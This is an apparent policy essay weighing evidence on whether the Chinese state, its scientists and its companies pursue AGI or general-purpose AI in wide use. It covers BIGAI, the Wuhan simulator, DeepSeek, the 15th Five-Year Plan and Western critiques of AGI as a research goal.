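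An agent that finds a baby crying on the floor needs U to recognise distress and to know how to pick up a toy, C to work out that the baby has probably dropped one, and V to care enough to stop what it was doing. A language model could describe the right thing to do, but Zhu would still call that imitation. BIGAI is trying to build such an agent with Tong Tong, its virtual child.

Zhu told Yuan that people wrongly equate general AI with big data, big computing power and large models. Chinese companies rushed to release competing models in 2023, in what became known as the "Battle of the Hundred Models", and in his view this wasted resources without producing a core breakthrough. He also accused the United States of promoting a "narrative" in which chips, data and computing power are barriers that other countries cannot overcome. A route to AGI that needs less of all three would suit a country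 short of advanced chips, which helps explain its appeal to officials, whether or not it works.

BIGAI therefore shows that parts of the Chinese state are willing to back an organisation whose declared purpose is human-like general intelligence, but not how much of national policy serves that purpose. Governments often support an ambitious institute as one bet among many, and BIGAI accounted for 39 of the 850 papers in CSET's collection.

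### The experiment in Wuhan

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that Zhu's ideas are being applied outside the laboratory, in the industrial city of Wuhan. The city has two related projects in the same high-tech zone.

The first began in May 2021, when the Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's administrators announced a "general artificial intelligence platform". Its centrepiece is Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles text, images and sound. The local AI computing centre, which hosts the model, was reportedly serving 300 companies by September 2024.

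The second project belongs to an institute that Peking University set up in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. Its researchers are building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people whose behaviour is meant to follow data from the real city. Officials could test policies in the simulator before imposing them on the city. Zhu has said the simulator could also monitor population movements and give early warning of social problems.

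The CSET researchers believe the system is meant for more than urban management. They think its developers want the AI to learn from constant contact with the city, and from values the Communist Party has approved, until it becomes AGI. As the AI improved, it would govern better, and governing would give it more to learn from. The researchers expect the system to spread across China if it succeeds, partly because Chinese governments commonly test new technology in one place first.

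Their account of the developers' hopes is convincing, but the inference from those hopes to a national AGI plan is weaker. The evidence for a nationwide rollout includes a slogan on the website of Wuhan AI Research, the institute behind Zidong Taichu, about being "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country". Many Chinese institutes would say the same about themselves. City officials might also want the simulator only to predict traffic or watch for unrest, which would justify the expense even if AGI never emerged.

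The researchers also found a January 2025 funding guide on general AI from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main sponsor of basic research, and took one section as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations of interacting agents but does not mention Wuhan or social governance. Their case is better supported by another section, which calls for "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks" that would let machines learn actively from their surroundings. An offer of national funding for research on human-like learning is closer to a state commitment than anything in the 850 papers.

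### What company leaders say

The plainest statements about AGI come from businesses. In July 2024 a Chinese reporter asked Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, why his company did not copy the design of Llama, Meta's freely available model, as most Chinese developers did. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*, Liang replied that copying would be reasonable for a company that wanted to make applications, but that "our destination is AGI". DeepSeek's researchers had spent months on a new way for models to keep track of earlier text, which cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design needed.

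Liang was still saying this two years later, when a record of a four-hour meeting with investors leaked. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he called AGI the "main quest" and admitted that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026), he was not interested in competing for consumer traffic or business revenue. He wanted each new model to help his staff build the next one, which he called "the fastest route to AGI" in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*.

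Liang's sincerity is hard to doubt. Founders often exaggerate to investors, but he told his that he would pass up easy money, and the company's record supports him. His sincerity is not necessarily evidence about the Chinese state, however. Liang's own hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek, and he told the investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if it failed. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, given the party's power over any Chinese company, but nothing in Liang's remarks suggests that he got the goal of AGI from Beijing.

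Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has said that the company was founded to "explore what AGI ultimately is". The introduction to the English translation of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* repeats this remark. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in September 2025, calling AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal".

There is less evidence for Moonshot AI. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, discussed the road to AGI with Zhang and others at a conference in June 2024. A photo caption in The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) expands the abbreviation to "Artificial Generative Intelligence". Appearing on a panel is a much weaker commitment than Liang's.

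Local officials have adopted the companies' vocabulary. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* describes Z.ai as the world's first listed company centred on "artificial general intelligence (AGI) foundation models". These are large language models that customers can already use, so the city was probably using the term to mean versatile AI rather than announcing that AGI had arrived.

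### Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and the frontier

In the summer of 2026 Chinese companies released models that were hard to reconcile with a national preference for cheap, practical AI. Z.ai released GLM 5.2, built for long tasks such as extended programming. Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cites analysts who thought K3 had narrowed the American lead. On ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said the two models had ended an "illusion" that the United States was pulling further ahead.

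A 2026 article in The Wire China cites these models as evidence against the view that China is "not AGI-pilled", slang for not being convinced that AGI is near and decisive. It argues that this view arose because analysts saw Beijing's interest in deploying AI across the economy and wrongly assumed that Chinese laboratories had no interest in frontier AI.

The models are strong evidence against that assumption. Developers don't train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters just for routine tasks like sorting customers' emails, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie is aiming for still more capable models. In June he predicted that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Mythos was so good at hacking that Anthropic at first restricted who could use it.

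But the best-known sceptics were writing mainly about the government. Kyle Chan, a researcher at RAND, argued in February 2026 that Chinese policymakers did not seem focused on a race to AGI. He had already documented the AGI ambitions of DeepSeek and Zhipu, so a powerful model from a private company does not contradict him. Companies can pursue AGI without a national programme, as OpenAI did for years before any American official proposed one.

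Beijing also has reasons other than AGI to want frontier models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points to diplomacy. K3 came out just before China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and other governments would pay less attention to Chinese proposals for AI rules if Chinese models were poor. K3's success also doesn't support Zhu's approach, because K3 is a large language model and his institute exists because he thinks such models are the wrong way to reach AGI.

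### One strategy with two parts

Those who believe that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI, and not only the country's scientists and companies, need an argument that connects the three. Matthew Johnson offered one in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025. He argued that Chinese strategy has "two inseparable pillars": frontier research, which would give the party control over general intelligence, and diffusion, which brings economic growth and political legitimacy. Under what Chinese officials call the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products.

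If Johnson is right, the adoption targets in the 2025 "AI+" Opinions are not evidence against an AGI programme. A government could want both AI agents throughout its economy and a human-level machine, and income from the agents might help pay for the machine. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the targets alone that Beijing has no interest in AGI. But it shows only that the two aims are compatible, so Johnson still had to show that the state holds both.

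He tried to do so with a history of official statements from 2017 onwards. The table lists the main statements and whether each names general AI. It uses Johnson's quotations and translations except where the original text is known to differ.

| Evidence | Names general AI? | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Once | One topic in basic research |
| Xi Jinping's Politburo session, 2018 | No | Frontier theory and control of core technology |
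| Founding of BIGAI, 2020 | Yes | Agents with core human cognitive abilities |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | Yes | Large models, with some support for other paths |
| Contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, 2023 | Yes | Applications by companies and project teams |
| Academy of Sciences software centre, 2024 | Yes | How large models work, and software to run them |
| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | Yes | Embodied, brain-inspired and other kinds of AI |
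| Xi's Politburo session, April 2025 | No | Theory, chips, software and applications |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | No | Large models in manufacturing |
| "AI+" Opinions, August 2025 | No | Adoption across the economy |

Johnson contradicts himself about whether the 2017 plan named general intelligence. He quotes the phrase 通用人工智能 from the plan as proof that general intelligence was a "core research target", but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the phrase by name. The plan does contain it, but only as a single research topic, which is weak support for the word "core". Johnson also says that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". By that standard, almost any speech in favour of advanced research would count as evidence of AGI ambitions.

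Much of Johnson's later evidence is about large models in general. The industry ministry told its officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models", where "general" again means versatile. Johnson concluded that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy". He read the "AI+" Opinions the same way. They never mention general AI, but he described the "AI-native" companies they encourage as having "operating logics rooted in general intelligence". The translator of Rong and Hu's article thinks Western analysts underestimate Chinese interest in AGI, yet still judged that Johnson had neglected the ambiguity of the Chinese term and that much of his evidence fitted general-purpose AI better.

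The Shanghai notice is stronger evidence than most items on the list because it names specific lines of research well beyond language models, as Beijing's document did two years earlier. However, both documents come from city governments, and none of the central government texts in the table after 2017 uses the term.

Oddly, Johnson left out the central text that would have helped his case most, the Politburo's 2023 readout. He was writing five months before the 15th Five-Year Plan, which mentions general intelligence twice and so supports his claim that the subject was gaining ground in Beijing. The plan also lists a brain-inspired system under brain science, which fits the long-standing interest in modelling the brain that Hannas and Chang have documented. That placement needs explaining if China means only versatile AI for the economy.

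## The case that China means general-purpose AI in wide use

Many people who follow Chinese AI policy think Beijing wants general-purpose AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and has no urgent plan to build AI that matches the human mind. Early in 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case. That September Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China. Chan (2026) tried to explain why officials in Beijing and Washington see the technology so differently in *Does China care about AGI?*, an issue of his newsletter High Capacity.

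These writers claim that 通用人工智能 in official documents usually means general-purpose AI. They also claim that Beijing does not expect human-level AI within a few years and so is not racing to build it first. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, because a government could use the phrase to mean human-level AI and still be in no hurry to build it. Much of the evidence offered for the first claim more strongly supports the second.

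### What *People's Daily* wrote in 2023

The argument starts from the ambiguity of the Chinese term, which the Politburo did not clarify when it promoted general AI in April 2023. ChinaTalk's Believer finds it hard to imagine that the leaders chose the term just after ChatGPT appeared without discussing human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that party media usually explain a big announcement afterwards, and that *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, did so about two months later.

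The newspaper's article took its title, 重视通用人工智能发展 ("Focusing on General AI Development" in Chan's translation), from the Politburo's wording. It contrasts specialised AI, which uses particular algorithms for particular tasks, with general AI, which can combine text, images and speech and draw on related experience when given a new task. The Skeptic adds that the newspaper described general AI as being in its "early stages", and concludes that the article was about software that can do several things and did not suggest that it would outthink people.

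But the Skeptic leaves out a sentence from the passage, which Chan quotes in both languages. In that sentence, the newspaper wrote that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise as a person does. The Chinese uses two idioms for this, the first of which, 举一反三, goes back to Confucius, who expected a student shown one corner of a square to work out the other three. The newspaper also expected general AI to solve problems "creatively". Most AGI researchers would accept this description of what they are trying to build.

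According to the philosopher Yan Hongxiu, 通 ("general") in the Chinese term can mean either that a system is not confined to one field or that it resembles human intelligence. *People's Daily* used both meanings within a few lines, but it compared general AI with people in how it approaches a new problem and set no level of performance. A child who has learned to open one kind of jar and then manages another is generalising like a person, years before she could do a lawyer's job. The passage therefore fits a good multimodal model about as well as it fits AGI, and doesn't clearly support either side.

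Other parts of the newspaper's coverage support the general-purpose reading more strongly. *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (The Star, 2023) reports on what appears to be the same article. The fields that stood to benefit were office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology. The obstacles included a lack of compute-in-memory chips, which process data where they store it, and the risks included online fraud and threats to privacy and intellectual property. Someone who expected human-level machines soon would probably have worried about larger risks. English readers could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion, because the report translated the term as "artificial general intelligence".

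The term "strong AI" appeared in the newspaper again in February 2025, when Gao Wen, who runs the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote that the field was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". The Believer gives this considerable weight. The Skeptic does not really answer it and turns to how ministries interpreted the Politburo. Gao had earlier co-written *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which puts "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese for "strong AI" and warns of machines with an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. At least one scientist with access to the leadership has therefore used "strong AI" to mean AGI in the full sense, so it would be rash to dismiss the same words in the 2023 article as a slip.

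### Ordinary uses in ministries and cities

The Skeptic then looks at how officials used the term. The industry ministry made general AI a focus of a funding round, but grouped it with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, the immersive virtual worlds technology companies promoted a few years ago. Local programmes for general AI listed health care, government services, urban management and self-driving cars.

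Beijing's city government followed this pattern within weeks of issuing its measures on general AI. In June 2023 it publicised ten exemplary uses of large AI models, in fields including finance, medicine and city management. Beijing Municipal Government's *Practical Applications of Large AI Models Launched in Beijing* (2023) gives the purpose as helping industrial users work more efficiently, raise quality and cut costs.

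Lists like these are weaker evidence than they seem, because a city that hoped for human-level AI in twenty years would still want better hospitals in the meantime, and its officials would still need results to show their superiors. The Believer also notes that local plans include brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning, meaning AI that works out what causes what. The Skeptic concedes that the plans were the first to focus on general AI, but replies that wanting a new approach to succeed does not make it succeed. That is true, but it doesn't address what the officials wanted.

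Slides from a research institute under the industry ministry are stronger evidence. CCID (2025) opens with the "current state of the general AI industry" (通用人工智能产业发展现状) and then gives the size of the world market for large language models. A technology that does not exist has no current sales to measure, so the institute's analysts evidently used "general AI" to mean products that companies were already selling.

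### A technology like the internet

Chan thinks Chinese policymakers treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, computers or the internet. Economists use the term for an invention that changes many industries, as electric motors did when factories of every kind adopted them. Chan says nobody "won" the internet, because a country benefits from such a technology by using it widely, whoever invented it.

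He sees the "AI+" initiative as the latest in a series of campaigns to spread computing through the economy, which officials have called informatisation, digitisation and "intelligentisation". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke connect it to the Chinese leadership's aim of moving away from growth based on cheap exports. China's leaders hope that AI in ordinary firms will raise productivity enough to help.

The comparison with electricity is Chan's own, and he does not quote a Chinese leader making it. Xi makes a larger claim, calling AI a "strategic technology" that will lead a new scientific and industrial revolution. The official texts closest to Chan's view are about priorities. State media summarised the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI under a headline that CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* translates as a call to be "Strongly Oriented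 Toward Applications". Gao, in the article that mentions strong AI, also wrote that AI has the typical features of a general-purpose technology (典型通用技术特征), according to the Chinese text on the website Laoyaoba. His word for "general-purpose", 通用, is also the first word of 通用人工智能. He saw no conflict between calling AI a general-purpose technology and expecting it to become strong.

Xi gave his most substantial speech on AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and ChinaTalk's staff interpreted it much as Chan would have. Aqib Zakaria said Americans hear a contradiction when Xi asks for AI to be both open and secure, but the Chinese position makes sense if AI is like the internet, something to spread as widely as possible and protect with good cybersecurity. Jordan Schneider, the host, agreed that nearly all the policy documents treat AI as a "normal technology". But he thought this view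 might be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and that Beijing would change course if a Chinese model turned out to be dangerous.

### No deadline and no finishing line

American talk of a race rests on the beliefs that AGI is close and that the first country to reach it will gain a lasting advantage. Chan finds little sign of either belief in Chinese official statements. Policy documents set dates for adopting AI, but none for when it is supposed to overtake people. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most influential Chinese policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. They also think it unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI at all.

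Chan's evidence for the second belief is weaker. He quotes Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, saying that Chinese teams can quickly copy and improve on a method once someone has shown that it works, as they did with electric cars. He also quotes Yang Qiang, who spoke at the same Beijing conference and pointed out that the internet began in America but China soon led in consumer applications. Neither man makes policy, and Chan's essay is about how officials differ from the technology industry.

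Official media have sometimes described the stakes in stronger terms. Gao called AI the "strategic commanding height" of competition between great powers and wrote that whoever gains the initiative will have more say in world affairs. Jiang reported in *China should seize new AI opportunities set to reshape global power dynamics* that a research unit at *People's Daily* expected new AI to reshape the "international pattern and order". Gao and the research unit plainly thought it mattered who was ahead. But more say in world affairs is less than the permanent dominance that many Americans fear, and a country could gain that influence by exporting good, cheap models.

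### The verb "explore" in the 2026 plan

The return of 通用人工智能 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, after years of near absence from national documents, tested the general-purpose reading. Supporters of that reading focused on the verb in the plan's phrase "exploring pathways". Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote in its newsletter that the phrase implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one route. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) also warns that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of "AGI", and concludes from the brief mention that Beijing is still focused on nearer-term applications.

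In *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, suggested two possible reasons for the caution. Beijing may doubt that ever larger models are the only route to more general AI, or it may not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept. She called the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The 2017 plan used the same words, so her description can be right only if they meant something else there.

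Both interpretations are good evidence that China has not announced a race. They are weaker evidence that China means general-purpose AI in wide use, and may even count against that claim, because doubting whether larger models will be enough makes sense only if the goal is something that larger models have not yet reached.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that readers could safely take the 2017 phrase to mean general-purpose AI. She argued that they could no longer assume this in 2026, because the new plan lists general AI separately from general-purpose large models. She still did not think Beijing was pursuing AGI urgently, and described it as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

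The plan's restraint may also have a domestic cause. Chen Changhua, a columnist at the Chinese business magazine Caixin, found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers were doing so well. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, links this to the government's fear that AI will disrupt the labour market, where a large share of graduates have trained for technical jobs that software could take over. If he is right, officials may say little about very capable AI because they take it seriously.

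### "AGI" as a business label

The English abbreviation "AGI" is no clearer than the Chinese term, because Chinese businesses use it to attract customers. A bar in Shanghai calls itself the "AGI Bar" and jokes that it is "all about bubbles". In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, an article for ChinaTalk, Qian uses the bar to show how little "AGI" can mean, and then examines a much larger example.

"Way to AGI" is a collection of shared documents that enthusiasts started in April 2023 on an office platform owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. By September 2025 it had attracted more than 2 million visitors. Among hundreds of documents, Qian found only two articles about AGI as a concept, both by the same author. She counted three of the 129 foreign sources that the site recommends as explicitly about AGI. Most of the material explains how to use ChatGPT, build a simple chatbot without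 writing code and make money from it. Some members promote paid courses that cost up to 5,000 yuan (about $700).

The site is a large example of people using "AGI" as loosely as the Chinese phrase is used, as a fashionable name for whatever ChatGPT does. But its users are hobbyists looking for extra income, so their usage doesn't show what the Politburo thinks.

Qian later showed that the absence of the label can also mislead. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that a system that trains on records of its own work had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American laboratories would describe work of this kind as a step towards AI that improves itself, which many of them expect to lead to AGI. The Shanghai researchers presented theirs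 in terms of "AI+" adoption, so an analyst who searched official and company documents for "AGI" could miss it.

### Whether the caution is sincere

The Believer suspects that Chinese officials profess restraint to reassure foreigners. Early in 2025 Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and technology, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". A government that was racing would have good reason to say the same, to avoid alarming Washington. The Skeptic points to how China treated its own companies. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, but had to wait months for regulators to finish new rules and grant a licence before it could open the chatbot to the public. Officials in a hurry would hardly have held back a leading Chinese company in the year when everyone was trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

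Chan rejects the idea of a secret race partly because Chinese officials mention 通用人工智能 openly. He points to state-run institutes for general AI in Beijing and Chongqing, and to a January 2026 report from a government think tank. His own argument about translation weakens this evidence. If officials usually mean general-purpose AI by the phrase, their openness about it does not show that they are open about AGI. He argues more convincingly that a government with something to hide would probably have stopped company founders from discussing AGI in public. He also proposes practical tests, involving chips, data centres and the release of models, that do not depend on what anyone says.

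Caution is also compatible with believing in AGI. The Believer notes that prominent Chinese figures worry that AI threatens human survival, which would be odd if they thought AGI impossible. In February 2026 the state-run *China Daily* published *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*, an interview in which a *People's Daily* commentator asked Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence and why safety should come first. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own, but the interview was clearly about superintelligence rather than general-purpose office software.

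The most serious objection to the general-purpose reading is the Jamestown Foundation's argument that Beijing wants both to spread AI through the economy and to develop AGI. Some of the same people do promote both, and at least one of them, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, treats the two goals as belonging together. He wrote about "AI+" for *People's Daily* with an official from the state planning agency, and their article begins with Xi's instruction to "stress application orientation" (Zhang and Huo, 2025). According to Qian, Zhang gave a speech on AGI in the same year, explaining how groups of AI agents could develop collective intelligence.

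A shortage of chips may also explain part of China's interest in diffusion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a companion piece to Chan's essay, attributes the emphasis on efficiency, adoption and robots partly to American limits on chip exports. A government that concentrates on applications for this reason might choose differently once it has the chips, so what it does now is an uncertain guide to what it ultimately wants.

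### Which "China"?

ChinaTalk ended its debate on whether China is racing to AGI by criticising the question for treating China as a single actor, when founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng dream of AGI, officials mostly want practical gains, and investors waver. Founders also disagree with one another. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that the best current systems are "far from AGI". The venture capitalist Allen Zhu called believers in AGI "delusional", then said a year later, in February 2025, that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. Quotations from the Chinese industry can therefore support almost any account of what China wants.

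Many of the scientists Qian quotes think human-level intelligence needs a body, so that a machine can act in the physical world and learn from what happens. That view suits a country with many factories. She found state-backed laboratories using the "AI+" policy to justify research on AGI, and academics arguing that AGI would help manufacturing and public administration. Other senior figures disagree. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more for China than the grand narrative of AGI.

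Some of the scientists' ideas appear to have reached China's top leadership. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured at the Politburo's April 2025 study session, thinks that AGI must not only process data but also sense, act on and adjust to its physical and social surroundings. The official headline from that session was about applications. Qian also noticed that the plan's wording on agents, robots and "swarm intelligence" closely follows how Chinese scientists had been describing the path to AGI.

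If Qian is right about where the wording came from, the scientists behind it and the officials who approved it may have meant different things by it. Some scientists may want robots because they think a mind has to learn from the physical world. Qian suspects that officials support the same research because China's birth rate is low and its workforce is shrinking.

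## The case against AGI as a goal of public programmes

Some researchers think no government should make AGI its goal, however China or the United States defines the term, but their reasons differ. Some find the concept too vague to aim at, while others expect achieving it to bring little immediate change. A few writers on national security fear that AGI would change so much that rival states would attack a project to build it before it succeeded.

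### Six traps in choosing a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to the concept of AGI. The sixteen authors, who include academics and staff of Google and the AI company Hugging Face, avoid defining AGI because they think disagreement about its meaning is part of the problem. They describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose poor goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

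In the "illusion of consensus", people all use the term "AGI" and wrongly assume that they want the same thing. One laboratory may mean a machine that thinks like a person, while another may mean software that does most paid work.

Using a vague concept in an experiment leads to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "supercharging bad science". They cite researchers who credited a model with "imagination" because it could link particular objects to their wider visual context. Nobody can test that claim without first defining imagination. Vague goals also make it easier to present a working tool as a scientific finding, or a surprising result as one the team had predicted.

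Researchers "presume value-neutrality" when they treat a choice about values as a technical one. For example, if a test of general intelligence includes mathematics but not the ability to calm a frightened patient, its designers have taken a view on which abilities matter, even if they never discussed the choice.

A "goal lottery" occurs when luck or incentives determine what a field works on. For decades, for example, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules.

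AI researchers incur "generality debt" when they rely on a system's versatility to postpone deciding what it is for. The term comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers face later when they take a shortcut now. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do and how well it copes with unfamiliar data, and researchers rarely specify in their papers which one they mean.

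"Normalised exclusion" means that a few people set goals on behalf of everyone else. A system meant to do almost anything for almost anyone would affect many communities and professions, but few of them have a say in its design, and most universities cannot afford the computing power to take part. As an example of the narrow goals that can result, the paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

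Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a variety of approaches, and a larger role for users and for experts from other fields. They accept that a single goal is sometimes useful, as it may be in fighting climate change. Most of the problems they describe would remain if everyone stopped saying "AGI", since companies would still pursue high scores on popular tests. Their claim that talk of AGI makes these problems worse is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than by comparing research that uses the term with research that doesn't.

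### Two of the traps in China's five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan can make it look as though researchers agree on how to reach general AI. Its clause about exploring pathways towards general AI lets Song-Chun Zhu's institute, the makers of large language models and robotics companies all say that they are carrying out national policy, although Zhu thinks language models are the wrong route. Officials can ignore this disagreement until they have to divide up the money, but the plan doesn't give them the way to compare projects that they will need by then.

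Making AGI a goal could also create "generality debt", where officials postpone choices about what a system is for. Suppose a province builds a computing centre "for general AI". Its officials do not have to choose between helping county hospitals read scans and helping farmers identify crop diseases, because a general system would in theory do both. They will face that choice later, when they find that the hospitals also need patient records in a usable form, doctors to check the results, and rules on who is liable for mistakes, none of which the computing centre provides.

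The criticism by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues applies less to the rest of the plan, which names several lines of research and lists specific uses in its "AI+" chapter, roughly as they recommend. It applies more strongly to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. That proposal has one goal, and its definition of AGI covers both a machine that equals people and one that surpasses the best of them, so members of Congress could all vote for it while expecting different machines.

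### Why crossing the threshold might change little

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that a company may soon build something that meets a common definition of AGI, but they don't think it would have much effect.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody who saw the first nuclear test could doubt that the bomb worked, and its use had immediate effects on the war and on world politics. They argue that AGI's arrival would be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects. When OpenAI released o3, a model that can search the web and run code while it reasons, the economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call it AGI, while others thought it was a marginal improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a much more competent version of o3 that could beat any human at chess by downloading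 a chess program, but could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it. Whether it counted as AGI would depend on the definition, and would make no difference to a business deciding whether to use it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument is that AI is likely to take decades to change the economy, as electricity, computers and the internet did. Firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise their work around those technologies, and governments had to write new rules. In medical research, for example, an AI system's achievements would depend partly on whether society let it run large experiments on people. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore think OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world more than the machine, so no one could tell whether a system met it by testing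 the system in a laboratory.

They also distinguish capability from power. A model might be able to run a power station, but it cannot do so until someone connects it to one. People can therefore choose how much authority to give AI, however capable it becomes.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the knowledge needed to build advanced models spreads too quickly for any country to keep a long lead. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Such a lead would matter little if the benefits took decades to arrive. They thought America's real advantage was that its businesses were better prepared to use AI, with more digital records, cloud computing and trained workers.

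They therefore think a Manhattan Project for AGI would be a mistake. The government could not tell when the project had succeeded or how much more to spend, and it would speed up model development when the main delays are elsewhere. China's "AI+" policy is closer to what they recommend, and their reasoning resembles Kyle Chan's remark that nobody "won" the internet.

Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly exclude military AI, which is the weakest part of their argument as a reply to the commission. A hospital may need years to change how it works, but an intelligence agency could use a better hacking tool within days. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos suggests that some capabilities matter as soon as they exist. A threshold can also matter because people attach consequences to it. OpenAI and Microsoft presumably negotiated a definition of AGI because something in their agreement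 depended on it.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan now grant

Eighteen months later, the two men and Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, founded a non-profit research organisation called STABL. In its founding essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect it to keep improving quickly.

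This is partly a change of emphasis. In their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI with electricity and said that a "normal" technology could be transformative. But in May 2025 they called even a long-term transformation of the economy uncertain. In 2026 they and Bommasani write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

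Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has an effect. AI may find promising drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials take years. They criticise both those who ignore this delay and those who think it settles the matter. They ask whether regulators could speed up trials, perhaps by replacing some testing with computer simulation. A government that followed their advice could spend heavily on AI without setting AGI as a target.

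The case against AGI as a goal depends heavily on whether AI can take over AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If it can, each generation of models might quickly build a better one, and a lead of a few months could grow. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in 2025 that they could be wrong to doubt this, and STABL plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. So far, AI has improved rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, but when leading AI agents tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected their papers.

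### Why a Manhattan Project might provoke rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose an American crash programme because they think superintelligence could give one country control over all the others. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The commission's proposal seems to rest on a similar belief. A race to AGI makes sense only if another country might get there first and the winner would gain something of great value. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a superintelligent system could speed up all future military research, and might find ways to locate hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave a rival unable to retaliate after an attack. If so, coming second would be a disaster, and a government that can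 give AI developers money and first claim on scarce supplies has a strong reason to do so.

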